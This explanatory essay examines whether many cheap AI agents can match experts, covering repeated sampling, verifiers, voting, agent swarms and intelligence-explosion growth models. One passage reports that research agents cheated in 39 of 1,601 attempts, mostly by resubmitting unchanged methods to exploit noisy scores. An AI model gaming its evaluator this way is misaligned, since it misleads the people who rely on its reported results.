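Suppose an expert nearly always solves a certain problem, while a cheap agent solves it in only 1% of its attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the coverage (the chance that at least one succeeds) is

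$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With 300 attempts, this is

$$1-0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it takes about 3/*p* attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. An agent that succeeds one time in ten needs about 30 attempts, and one that succeeds one time in 10,000 needs about 30,000. If a test reveals each success immediately, the agents can stop at the first one, which takes 1/*p* attempts on average. Someone who would otherwise pay an expert $1,000 therefore saves money on average if each attempt with a 1% chance of success costs less than $10, including the test.

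Repeated attempts only help if the agent has some chance of success on each one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem in a set from programming contests. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of the problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. The Pythia models, which probably saw less code in training, didn't solve any. That doesn't prove the problems were impossible for them, because an agent with a one-in-10,000 chance of success on each attempt would still fail all 10,000 about 37% of the time.

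The attempts also mustn't all fail on the same problems. An agent with an average success rate of 1% might succeed 10% of the time on one problem in ten and never solve the others. Its coverage would then never exceed 10%, however often it tried. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B solved maths problems 27% of the time on average. If the problems had all been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have given 96% coverage. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

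Finally, something has to recognise the correct solution. Let τ be the chance that a verifier accepts a correct solution and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Each attempt then produces an accepted, correct solution with probability *a* = τ*p*, and an accepted solution of any kind with probability *s* = τ*p* + *f*(1 − *p*). If the system submits one of the accepted solutions at random, Iyengar shows that it succeeds with probability

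$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^k\right).$$

The part in brackets is the chance that the verifier accepts anything, and it approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows. The fraction *a*/*s* is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and more attempts don't change it. For 300 attempts with a 1% success rate, and a verifier that never rejects a correct solution, the results are:

| Wrong solutions the verifier accepts | Chance of submitting a correct one |
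|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 88% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | 17% |

If a verifier accepts one in every 100 wrong solutions and checks an expert who is right 95% of the time, only about one accepted solution in 1,900 is wrong. With the cheap agents, half of the accepted solutions are wrong. Weaker agents therefore need a more accurate verifier, and a company that replaces its experts with cheap agents may need a much better one than it had.

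### When most attempts are wrong

A majority vote doesn't need a verifier, but adding voters makes the agents' most common answer more likely to win even when it is wrong. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if each agent usually gets a yes-or-no question wrong, adding agents makes the vote less accurate.

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time but gives no single wrong answer more than 5% of the time. The right answer will almost always win if the vote is large. If 40% of the attempts make the same mistake, that wrong answer will win instead.

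*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting does harm. Two small models each answered 198 graduate-level science questions 64 times. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 66% for Llama-3-8B. But average accuracy rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama.

Both results are possible because voting moves the accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100%. A question the model gets right 15% of the time can lose at most 15 points, while one it gets right 40% of the time can gain 60 if the wrong answers are split. A few large gains can therefore outweigh many small losses. This is fine for someone who only cares about the average score, but a scientist with one hard question is more likely to be worse off. Larger models might do better on these questions, but they would presumably have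 the same problem on questions that are hard for them.

More attempts can produce more correct answers without making a vote better at selecting them. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 attempts raised coverage, the share of hard geometry problems with at least one correct attempt, from 60% to 69%, while a voting method's accuracy stayed at 38%.

### Cheap attempts at fixing software

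Software is a better test of whether quantity can replace ability, because developers can run code to check whether it works. In 2024, Brown and colleagues used DeepSeek-Coder-V2 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of problems that users had reported in open-source programs. It fixed 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Even five DeepSeek attempts fixed more problems than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both much stronger models, and cost less than a third as much.

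However, the same tests selected the successful attempts and graded the final result. A developer with a newly reported bug usually doesn't have a test that shows whether a fix is correct.

Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, removed this advantage. They used GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, on 500 similar problems. AI critics first rejected fixes that looked wrong, and AI judges then compared the remaining ones in pairs, without seeing the tests used for grading. The results were:

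- 67.0% for a single attempt
- 76.4% for the fix that the judges picked from eight attempts
- 79.0% if the judges had always picked a correct fix when there was one

So the judges captured most of the possible gain. But going from eight to 16 attempts raised coverage by only 0.2 points. In 89% of the cases where the system failed, none of the eight fixes was correct, so even perfect judges couldn't have helped.

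The cheap model also didn't clearly save money. With three comparisons per pair, the system fixed 76.2% of the problems at $1.10 each, while a published result for Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, was 76.4% at $1.05. Sunkaraneni and colleagues warn that this isn't a fair price comparison because the two costs come from different settings. Eight cheap attempts can run at the same time, which might matter more to some customers than a difference of five cents per problem.

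By the same theorem, a judge that picks the better of two fixes only 55% of the time could identify it reliably by comparing them many times, if its errors were independent. In practice, judges repeat one another's mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one maths benchmark fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Better information can still help. When Sunkaraneni and colleagues gave a judge access to the rest of a program's code, the share of problems solved rose from 67.0% to 69.6%, though the judge was choosing from the same set of fixes.

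### Cutting a hard task into small ones

If no single agent can do a whole task, several may still be able to do it by dividing it up. Ought (2018), a non-profit research organisation, called this factored cognition. It asked whether people could answer difficult questions by splitting the thinking into small pieces and giving each piece to someone who doesn't know the whole problem. The strong version of this idea is that any hard task can be split this way. If that is true, enough agents of limited ability could eventually do anything an expert can do.

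As with the team that shared its discoveries, dividing a task makes repetition much more efficient if somebody can check each piece. Suppose a task has 100 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. It gets the whole task right only 0.6% of the time (0.95<sup>100</sup>), so it would take about 500 full attempts, or 50,000 steps, to have a 95% chance of success. If a verifier checks every step and the agents can try each one up to three times, they succeed with probability

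$$\left(1-0.05^3\right)^{100} \approx 99\%,$$

and they need only about 105 steps on average.

Ought ran several experiments with people, including one its *Factored Cognition* page calls Relay Programming. Programmers took turns solving mathematical puzzles, each working for ten minutes before leaving the problem to somebody else. One puzzle about prime numbers needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which a programmer could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the puzzle. Factored cognition needs pieces like this, but somebody had to realise that the puzzle required one.

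In another experiment, Ought asked people to judge arguments about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, but not the review or the other steps. They could identify some bad arguments because a single step looked implausible. But every step of a false argument can look reasonable to someone who hasn't read the review, so the method depends on dividing the argument in the right places.

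Early tests with language models were encouraging but narrow. EleutherAI, an AI research group, found that GPT-3 could do some arithmetic tasks only by dividing them up. Arithmetic is an easy case because schools teach a standard method for breaking a long sum into single digits, but there is no such method for a new scientific problem.

The main objection is that some insights can't be divided among workers. For example, suppose two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed from a chessboard, and the task is to cover the other 62 squares with 31 dominoes. This is impossible, because every domino covers one black and one white square, and the two missing corners have the same colour. The proof takes one sentence once somebody thinks about the colours, but a thousand workers who each tried to fill one region would learn very little.

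Cheap agents could still solve the puzzle. If each has a 1% chance of thinking about the colours, at least one of 300 will probably find the proof, which is easy to check. But this means having every agent try the whole problem rather than dividing it among them, and it fails if none of them is capable of having the idea.

Critics accept that much work can be divided, as it is on assembly lines. But they argue that the strong hypothesis holds only if every essential piece of a project can be divided, so one piece that only an expert can do is enough to stop the project. Defenders reply that the experiments involved few people and divided the work only a little, so we can't infer from them what much larger groups could do. That is fair, but it also means that the experiments provide little support for the strong hypothesis.

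### Kasparov against the World

Yudkowsky cites a 1999 chess match as evidence that large groups lack depth. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played against the public on a Microsoft website. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They had a day to vote on each move and played whichever got the most votes. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

The voters had help from strong players. Four young experts recommended moves and explained their reasons, and others analysed the game on a public forum. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old American and one of the four experts, suggested an unusual queen move on the World's tenth turn that made the game much harder for Kasparov. The voters followed her recommendations for most of the rest of the game.

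So the World was more like a research team with an expert in charge than a crowd of equals. It played far better than most of its members could have alone, and Kasparov later said he had put more work into this game than into any other. But we can't tell how much the crowd added, because Krush didn't also play him alone with the same amount of time. Kasparov could also read his opponents' plans on the public forum.

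The game is therefore weak evidence that numbers can't replace ability. In a similar online game in 2025, more than 143,000 people managed a draw against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, in a version of chess with a shuffled starting position. The 1999 game does suggest that weaker players can contribute a lot when an expert tells them which lines are worth examining.

### Expensive planners and cheap workers

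The software company Cursor has tried a similar arrangement with AI agents. Earlier in 2026, it had a large group of agents build a web browser from scratch. The result worked as a proof of concept but fell far short of a polished product. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin describes how Cursor then had agents rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the original code, its tests or the internet.

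Planner agents split the goal into pieces, and worker agents carried them out. Cursor then measured how many of the queries in a large test suite the new database answered correctly. The agents didn't know that this suite existed. Cursor tried four combinations of models:

| Planner | Worker |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 |

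After four hours, the four runs had scores between 73% and 85%, and all of them eventually reached 100%. Their costs varied much more. Using GPT-5.5 for everything cost $10,565, while using Opus 4.8 to plan and the cheaper Composer 2.5 to do the work cost $1,339. Most of the difference came from the workers, which cost $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 run and $411 in the other.

Lin argues that a large project needs a top model at only a few moments, such as choosing the overall design. Once a good planner has written detailed instructions, cheap workers can follow them. In the $1,339 run, the planner wrote a small fraction of the tokens but accounted for about two thirds of the cost. This supports a limited kind of replacement, since cheap agents did most of the work but an expensive model still made the important decisions.

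A stronger planner didn't always save money. Fable 5's tokens cost about twice as much as Opus 4.8's, but it used so many fewer that its planning cost slightly less. However, its workers used several times as many tokens as Opus 4.8's workers, which made the whole run substantially more expensive. Perhaps Fable 5's plans left more for the workers to figure out, though Lin doesn't say so.

How the agents were organised also made a large difference. Cursor ran the same models in its older system, where scores after four hours ranged from 11% to 77%. With Grok 4.5, the old system produced 68,000 code changes in two hours and more than 70,000 conflicts before Cursor paused it. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours. With Fable 5 as the planner, both systems eventually passed every test, but the database engine was 64,305 lines of code in the old system and 9,908 in the new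 one.

These results come from Cursor, which sells AI coding tools. All four graded combinations used groups of agents. Cursor also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on their own but graded those runs only informally, so we don't know whether one strong agent could have done the job as well for less.

SQLite is also an unusually favourable project. Its manual describes in detail what the finished program should do, which the experts who designed SQLite had to decide for themselves. The models had probably seen SQLite's public code in training. The test suite checks whether the database gives the right answers, but not how fast it is or whether data survives a power cut.

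### Research with a score and research without one

Research experts often have to decide what is worth trying. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) compared agents with people at this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The task, which a program could score, was to train small AI models out of unwanted behaviour, such as deceiving users or telling them what they want to hear. For each of ten behaviours, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them and sharing the results on a forum.

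The human baseline came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours and could spend up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Five agents would cost $128 for 6.4 hours, not counting the computers that trained the models, while one researcher would cost $1,200 for eight hours.

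Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could improve theirs after each test. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 methods, and the best of many noisy measurements is usually too high.

The number of attempts alone could explain a large advantage. There were only about four human ideas per behaviour. If the human ideas and the agents' methods had come from the same bell curve, the best of 150 would still be about 1.6 standard deviations better than the best of four. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an agent's typical idea is better than a researcher's. The agents' results are still useful, because a developer who needs a good method can use the best one. On every behaviour, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents hadn't seen.

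It does suggest that the agents didn't need experts to give them a starting idea. In 30 further runs, agents started from one of the human ideas and did about as well as agents that chose their own. Chen and colleagues see a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

The experiment also shows how a large number of attempts gives agents more chances to fool a verifier. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would raise its score.

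In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that no program could score. They took one question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an Opus 4.8 agent, which could hand work to other agents. Each run had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented computers. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would grade submissions to a leading AI conference.

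The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems with the computers and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas were similar to the ones the researchers had started with. But the papers scored 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents gave up on promising ideas after small, badly designed tests. One planned to explore for about 42 hours but settled on a method after five. They also stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a shortage of computing doesn't explain the result.

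Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team already doubted that AI would soon improve itself explosively. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in a multi-agent setting, had most of the same problems. The researchers couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, so the results may not apply to the best systems.

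The two studies used the same model for their main experiments, so their results probably differ largely because of the kind of task. Chen and colleagues' agents got a score after every test, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents got feedback only from AI reviewers and mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of trying a new approach.

Running 300 attempts at each paper might produce a good one, but somebody would still have to find it. One AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts of papers the experts later rejected. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but since neither paper was good, we can't tell whether it would have recognised a good one. An expert could read all 300, but that would take much of the time the agents were supposed to save.

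## When would a growing population of AI researchers speed up its own improvement?

A population of AI researchers speeds up its own improvement if better software adds researchers faster than new ideas become harder to find. Most forecasts of an intelligence explosion represent these two effects with a single equation from economics. Much of the dispute about agent groups concerns its parameter λ, which measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at the same time.

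### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy. For AI research, it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta},$$

where *A* is the quality of the software, *R* is research effort (roughly, the number of researchers) and δ is a constant. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, which is what people usually mean by the pace of progress:

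$$g = \delta\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doing so raises the pace by only 41%, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The other exponent, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the pace halves every time the software doubles in quality, unless the number of researchers rises.

A human research team with a fixed staff therefore slows down. If β is 1, its pace falls to an eighth of the original after *A* doubles three times. To keep a steady pace, the team has to hire enough people for *R*<sup>λ</sup> to grow as fast as *A*<sup>β</sup>.

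The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses their estimate that research effort grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2015. Rounding this to 4%, and assuming that productivity grows by 1.25% a year and that λ is 0.75, gives

$$\beta = \frac{0.75 \times 4\%}{1.25\%} = 2.4.$$

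At these values, each time productivity doubles, the economy needs about nine times as many researchers to keep progressing at the same pace.

Using Bloom's figure of 2.4 for AI software would be a mistake, because β depends on how we measure *A*, and that figure is based on economic productivity. If we replaced *A* with its square, for example, β would fall by half even though the research itself had not changed. A forecast about AI needs a β for whatever measure of software it uses.

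Now suppose that AI agents do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Let *A* measure how many equally good agents those chips can run. Doubling *A* then doubles *R* without any hiring, so we can replace *R* with a multiple of *A*, and the pace becomes proportional to

$$A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If λ is smaller than β, the agents still improve themselves, but each round takes longer than the one before. Here are three cases in which the first doubling takes six months:

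| λ | β | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 13% less time than the last | 2.9 years |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | The same time | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 15% more time than the last | 10.1 years |

In the top row, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many fit into 3.9 years. No real software can become infinitely good, and Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that people who use these models generally expect them to fail before then. They claim that the curve could fit well for a while, and that the software could improve enormously in that time.

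### Ten thousand researchers at once

Switching from people to agents would also cause a sudden jump in research effort. If 10,000 agents replace one equally good researcher, the pace rises by a factor of

$$10{,}000^{0.5} = 100 \quad\text{or}\quad 10{,}000^{0.7} \approx 630,$$

depending on whether λ is 0.5 or 0.7.

A jump of that size is conceivable for a whole company. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one test of AI research tasks, agents used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 10,000 for each member of a staff of 2,000. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and they assume that agents as good as human experts would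 cost no more to run than today's agents.

A jump could still matter a great deal, even if it isn't an explosion. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 1, so the loop slows down as the software improves. If the agents start at 100 times the human pace, the software has to become 10,000 times better before they slow to the human pace. If people could have kept doubling its quality every six months, the same improvement would have taken them 6.6 years. According to the equation, the agents would need about 17 months.

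The number of AI researchers can also grow for reasons other than their own discoveries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses exponents from Bloom to calculate that if their number grew very quickly for a decade after they matched human research effort, productivity would rise about 50-fold, even though λ is far below β. That rise is equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace.

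### What forecasters assume about λ

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make a detailed case for the loop in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They begin with AI that can do all AI research and ask whether progress would then accelerate without new hardware. In their illustrative model, as Naam describes it, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, but each software improvement is harder to find than the last. If papers measure useful output, λ is 1, and progress accelerates if β is below 1.

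Chan and colleagues, including Eth, Davidson and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, use a higher λ of 1.40. In their model, doubling research effort therefore makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast (2<sup>1.40</sup> is 2.64), as Naam reports.

This is hard to accept as a description of how researchers work together. It would mean that researchers help each other more as their numbers grow, with no limit, so that 10,000 of them make progress about 400,000 times as fast as one. Ord treats λ as at most 1, as does Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

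The 1.40 is an average of estimates that Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. A count of language-model papers misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as a way of connecting layers that came from computer vision. Chan and colleagues also point out that computing grew rapidly over the same years. Some of the progress Ho and Whitfill attribute to research may have come from more chips.

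With β at 1.01, their values put λ 0.39 above β. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, when a year of today's progress would take around five weeks. On the same assumptions, software quality in the equation becomes infinite less than two months later.

### Why a lower λ may not stop the loop

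Someone who thinks 1.40 is much too high might conclude that the forecast collapses, but that doesn't follow. Past data mainly constrain the ratio of the two exponents, known as the returns to research effort:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

When progress is steady, this ratio equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software quality doubled seven times while research effort doubled five times, *r* would be 1.4. The data would fit a λ of 1.4 with a β of 1 and a λ of 0.7 with a β of 0.5 equally well. In both cases, progress would accelerate after full automation because *r* is above 1.

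A lower λ still makes the explosion slower. If we keep Chan and colleagues' ratio of 1.39 but set λ at 0.6, β falls to 0.43. The pace then takes about three years to increase tenfold instead of 17 months, and the software has to double about 20 times to get there instead of eight or nine.

Understanding AI reports Ord's estimate that λ is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Ord explains λ as a tradeoff between time and total work. At 0.5, a hundred agents finish a job ten times as fast as one agent but use ten times as many agent-hours. At 0.7, they finish 25 times as fast and use four times as many agent-hours.

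He says this range is very much in line with economists' estimates for human teams. If that is right, agents and people lose about the same amount to duplication, and replacing one with the other barely changes *r*. If agents are worse at dividing up work than the people in the historical data, the result could change. For example, if the human researchers had a λ of 1 and an *r* of 1.39, then β is 0.72, and agents with a λ of 0.6 would have an *r* of about 0.83, below the threshold of 1 for accelerating improvement.

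Ord's range is based on today's agents, so it could rise as developers train them to work together. Understanding AI adds that AI research may suit teams unusually well, because it consists of long tasks on which agents can check their progress. But nobody has measured λ for close to 20 million agents, and an average over small groups is a poor guide to how much the last million would contribute.

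There is also real doubt about whether *r* is above 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are wide, and for two of the three fields they include values below 1. The lowest goes down to 0.38. Ho and Whitfill also tried a different method based on OpenAI's spending and staff since late 2022. Software efficiency grew at a rate of about 1.1 a year, computing at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. Giving computing two thirds of the weight, the returns are

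$$\frac{1.1}{0.67\times1.3+0.33\times0.85} \approx 0.96.$$

That is slightly below the line, even before allowing for the computing power that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu (2025) study this separate limit in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from four AI companies.

### Naam's case for weaker returns

Naam argues that adding agents helps less than any of these exponents imply. Even under a power law, he points out, doubling output can take far more agents if the exponent is small. It takes four times as many if λ is 0.5, 32 times as many if λ is 0.2, and over a thousand times as many if λ is 0.1. If returns are logarithmic, adding agents eventually helps even less.

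The gap between these rules is modest for small groups and enormous for large ones. This table shows the pace of progress compared with one researcher. For the logarithmic rule, it assumes that each doubling of the group adds as much as the first researcher did:

| Rule | 100 researchers | 10,000 researchers | 1 billion researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.4 | 631 | 398,000 | 4 trillion |
| λ = 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 1 billion |
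| λ = 0.7 | 25 | 631 | 2 million |
| λ = 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 32,000 |
| Logarithmic | 7.6 | 14 | 31 |

Naam makes a similar comparison, using experiments on groups of up to about 100 agents and extending the curves to a billion. He concludes that forecasters assume gains orders of magnitude larger than those in real experiments.

Logarithmic returns to adding researchers can't sustain an explosion if every doubling of software quality makes further progress harder by a fixed percentage. Suppose each doubling makes ideas twice as hard to find (β = 1) and the loop starts with one researcher. After ten doublings, there are 1,024 researchers, who together do 11 times as much as the first one did. But ideas are 1,024 times harder to find, so the pace is only about 1% of what it was at the start.

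More researchers could still be useful. Genewein and colleagues call it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would have negligible impact on research. Even under the logarithmic rule in the table, a million of them would work about 21 times as fast as one. The gain is smaller for a laboratory that already has 1,000 people. By the same rule, it works about 11 times as fast as one researcher, so replacing its staff with a million agents would only roughly double its pace.

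Extending the curves from 100 agents to a billion is a big leap, and Naam says he would like more data. The same objection applies to anyone who extends a power law that far. Another problem with Naam's figures is that most of the experiments measured scores.

### Do benchmark scores measure research output?

Benchmark scores can rise logarithmically with the number of agents even when the pace of research follows a power law, so scores alone can be misleading about how much extra agents speed up research. Suppose that agents gain 10 points each time their accumulated progress grows tenfold, and that the pace of research rises with the square root of the number of agents (λ = 0.5). With a fixed deadline, ten times as many agents make about 3.2 times as much progress, which adds 5 points. Another tenfold increase in agents adds another 5.

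Ord gives an example of this problem from chess. Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, are logarithms of a more basic quantity that determines the odds of one player beating another. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, so their odds against a fixed opponent have improved exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, and it isn't obvious which scale a growth model should use.

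Percentage scores are even harder to interpret near their maximum. An agent that improves from 90% to 99% gains nine points, and one that improves from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one, but both now make a tenth as many errors. If any error makes a long task fail, the smaller gain could be just as useful.

Experimenters can avoid some of this by measuring how long groups of different sizes take to reach the same result. In the Opus 5.5 tests, ten agents could eventually match what 100 had done in two hours. If they needed 6.3 hours, λ would be 0.5 between 10 and 100 agents. It would be 0.7 if they needed 10 hours, and 1 if they needed 20. Because λ measures how much time larger groups save, the finding that they mainly save time isn't evidence for logarithmic returns in the growth model.

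However, this method works only if every group can reach the same result. Wang and colleagues saw scores fall when single teams grew from 64 to 100 agents, and no positive λ fits a group that does worse with more members. A λ measured on scored tasks may also be too high for research where it takes months to learn whether an idea was good.

In his strongest argument, Naam expects self-improvement to depend on conceptual breakthroughs, and he thinks parallel agents are much better at searching through many small variations. λ would be larger if progress came from thousands of separate small savings, because agents can look for them in parallel and add them up. A larger group gains very little when progress depends on the single best idea, as the consulting firm did when it went from a thousand analysts to ten thousand. AI research has included both kinds of progress, so one exponent may not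 describe it well.

### Many weak researchers and one strong one

The standard equation also ignores differences in researchers' ability. In Tadepalli's example, it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. Ho and Whitfill similarly doubt that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have much effect on the world.

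Tadepalli therefore separates two ways AI can improve. Efficiency is how much research an AI system does per unit of computing on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. People have to do the rest. Research needs every kind of task, so doing more of one kind doesn't fully make up for a shortage of another.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit total research output. Under Tadepalli's formula, even unlimited computing raises output to at most about six times what the human staff could produce alone if agents can perform half of the tasks, and about 370 times if they can perform 90%. If only capability improves, agents can take on new tasks, but the same amount of computing has to be spread across more tasks.

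An explosion in this model needs sufficiently high returns on both. Tadepalli measures each as the number of times it doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and both have to be above 1. His estimates are:

- 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22
- 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52

The loop became explosive in 49% of his simulations. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency is improving, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. The loop never became explosive in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth.

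So making agents cheaper isn't enough. A company that can run ten times as many agents makes rapid progress on the tasks they can do, but eventually has to wait for people to do the rest. Tadepalli still has to assume that the share of tasks left for people shrinks in a regular way as AI improves. If a few tasks, such as deciding which problems are worth working on, turn out to be far harder than the rest, capability could become the tighter limit.

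### Why no fixed λ can hold forever

Trammell objects that all of these estimates use a fixed λ. Any fixed λ above zero implies that enough researchers could make progress as fast as anyone likes. If λ is 0.5, for example, doing a year of research in ten minutes takes about 2.8 billion times as many researchers. Trammell thinks such a speedup is plainly impossible, however many researchers there are. No number of engineers with today's tools can double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

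AI research has the same kind of serial depth. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more chips won't necessarily finish the run sooner. In the earlier example where agents started at 100 times the human pace, the software would at first double in quality about every two days, but Chan and colleagues note that training runs for leading models can take three months or more.

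A laboratory can't try every possible model at once. Trammell considers a model with 10 trillion parameters, each with only two possible values. There would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion different versions, and storing them all would take a structure far larger than the observable universe. Agents therefore have to choose which experiments to run, and earlier results help them choose.

Trammell proposes that useful research effort is limited by either the number of researchers or the technology for dividing up and combining their work, whichever is scarcer. He calls the latter parallelization technology. It includes software for running teams of agents, and simulators that let engineers test many changes at once. He thinks it has usually kept up with the number of human researchers, so economists had little reason to include it in their models. Automated researchers could multiply much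 faster than human researchers have.

He distinguishes three cases:

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the standard model's conclusion stands.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the pace of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

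A simplified example uses the λ of 0.7 and β of 0.5 from the table of three growth paths, and assumes that the chips can always run more agents than can usefully work together. If each doubling of software quality also doubles the number of agents that can usefully work together, the next doubling takes 13% less time, as before. If it raises that number by 74%, the next doubling takes only 4% less time. At 64%, each doubling takes as long as the one before, even though λ is well above β.

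So a high value of *r* in past data isn't enough to predict an explosion, because forecasters also need to know how quickly people or agents can get better at organising research. In Trammell's model, a low value of *r* still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, so the historical estimates are more useful for arguing against an explosion than for predicting one.

Trammell thinks automated research would probably still produce an explosion, partly because agents can become more intelligent as well as more numerous. He suggests giving different-sized groups of agents a fixed period to work on a well-defined problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently. Experimenters could then see at what size extra agents start duplicating work, and whether better coordination tools change that size. This would measure λ at different group sizes instead of assuming it is constant.

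### The time each round takes

Ord reaches a related conclusion by looking at how long an improvement takes to feed back into research. The standard equation treats this feedback as instant, so each idea immediately makes the agents slightly better at having the next one. In practice, somebody has to build and test the improvement, and perhaps train a new model, before it can help. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

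The loop can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks toward zero. If the generation time has a minimum, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so total progress by that date is finite, even if every round improves the software far more than the one before.

Ord takes a simple example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who described it in 1985. Suppose that AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The researchers run on those computers, so they also become twice as fast, and the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on. The total time is

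$$2 + 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 4 \text{ years},$$

at which point computers become infinitely fast.

If no round can take less than three months, the first four rounds take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later round also takes three. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast. From then on, their speed still increases 16-fold every year, but the growth rate no longer rises.

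Ord considers a minimum like this very likely. An agent can complete a round in seconds by rewriting its own instructions, but he expects that kind of improvement to run out quickly if nobody changes the underlying model. Designing better training takes months, and replacing the machines that make advanced chips can take decades. He finds it plausible that progress would first accelerate as AI took over from people, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate, then level off as the software approached a limit.

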